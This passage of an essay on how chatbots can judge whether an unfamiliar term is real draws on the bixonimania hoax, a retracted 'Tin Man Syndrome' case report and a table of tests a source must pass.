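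These models are now old, but the experiment shows why leaving a term as it stands is a legitimate option. A model that wrote "the note reports raised serum neurostatin, a test I can't identify" would have made no error by Omar and colleagues' standard, and would have told the doctor which word to check. If the word was a typo for a real test, the doctor could correct it, whereas an explanation of neurostatin would hide the mistake.

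As with BullshitBench, a fair trial of the warning would also include real terms with unusual names.

### What a source must show

A chatbot that searches for a term needs a way to tell whether the pages it finds show how a community uses the term. A professional appearance isn't enough. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of Omar's co-authors, says that current models can treat confident medical language as true by default, and that how a claim is written affects them more than whether it is correct. The bixonimania preprints had an abstract, tables and *p*-values, so at a glance they looked like medical research.

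Publication in a journal isn't enough either. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a report of a healthy man with his heart in his abdomen, a condition called "Tin Man Syndrome". According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, the report plagiarised a 2015 April Fools' joke, and the journal retracted it within weeks of the first public doubts. Retraction Watch (2025) adds that the authors had been unable to supply documents showing the case was real. Someone who found both papers might have counted the copied joke as a second sighting of the syndrome.

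An odd name isn't evidence that something is fake. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event in Cambridge where four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest speakers got the most votes for lying. One of them worked in galactic archaeology, which reconstructs the Milky Way's history from the chemistry of old stars, and one audience member thought the name was "too cool" to be real. A chatbot that judged terms by how they sounded would reject galactic archaeology and might well accept serum neurostatin.

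Better tests follow from asking what went wrong in these cases.

| What the source must show | A source that fails | A source that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page contains the term itself | the "black swan" pages that Google linked to for a saying about a swan and a hurricane | CFAR's essay on double crux |
| The writer is a real member of the group | Izgubljenovic, of a university that doesn't exist | Kamp, who worked on FreeBSD |
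| People use the term in their own work and don't just explain it | the *Cureus* article, which had no patient with bixonimania | FreeBSD programmers who called a real argument a bikeshed |
| The use doesn't merely repeat another source | the Tin Man report | a second project's mailing list, with its own arguments |
| The rest of the text doesn't take the claim back | "this entire paper is made up" | a contract whose later clauses keep to its definition |

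If somebody has stipulated what a term means, one text can be enough to establish its meaning. A contract's definition of "Trademarks" needs no confirmation from a second contract, and CFAR's essay would have been good evidence, from the day it appeared, of what its instructors meant by "double crux". Words whose meaning depends on shared habit, like "bikeshedding", need several independent uses as evidence, because a single page may show only one person's idea of the word.

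When a term names a disease, a chatbot has to establish what the term means and whether anyone has the disease. The preprints established what "bixonimania" was supposed to mean, since their writers had coined it, but only doctors who had seen patients could establish whether anyone had it. The *Cureus* article shows how easily a citation can be mistaken for that kind of evidence. A chatbot should therefore trace each mention back to its origin and count the separate origins, not the pages. In late 2024, this would have traced two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article to one team in Gothenburg.

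The same tests work for private terms if the chatbot can see the group's own records. Nothing on the public web shows what "goose ticket" means, but a few messages in which the five colleagues apply it to different complaints would easily pass the tests. If the chatbot can't see those messages, it can ask a colleague who was there when the geese came back.

The right answer can also change after the search results change. Since Nature published its account, journalists and researchers have used "bixonimania" as the name of a hoax, and several chatbots have corrected their answers. A chatbot that still replied "there is no such term" would now be wrong, because a community has settled on using the word for a disease that Osmanovic Thunström made up.
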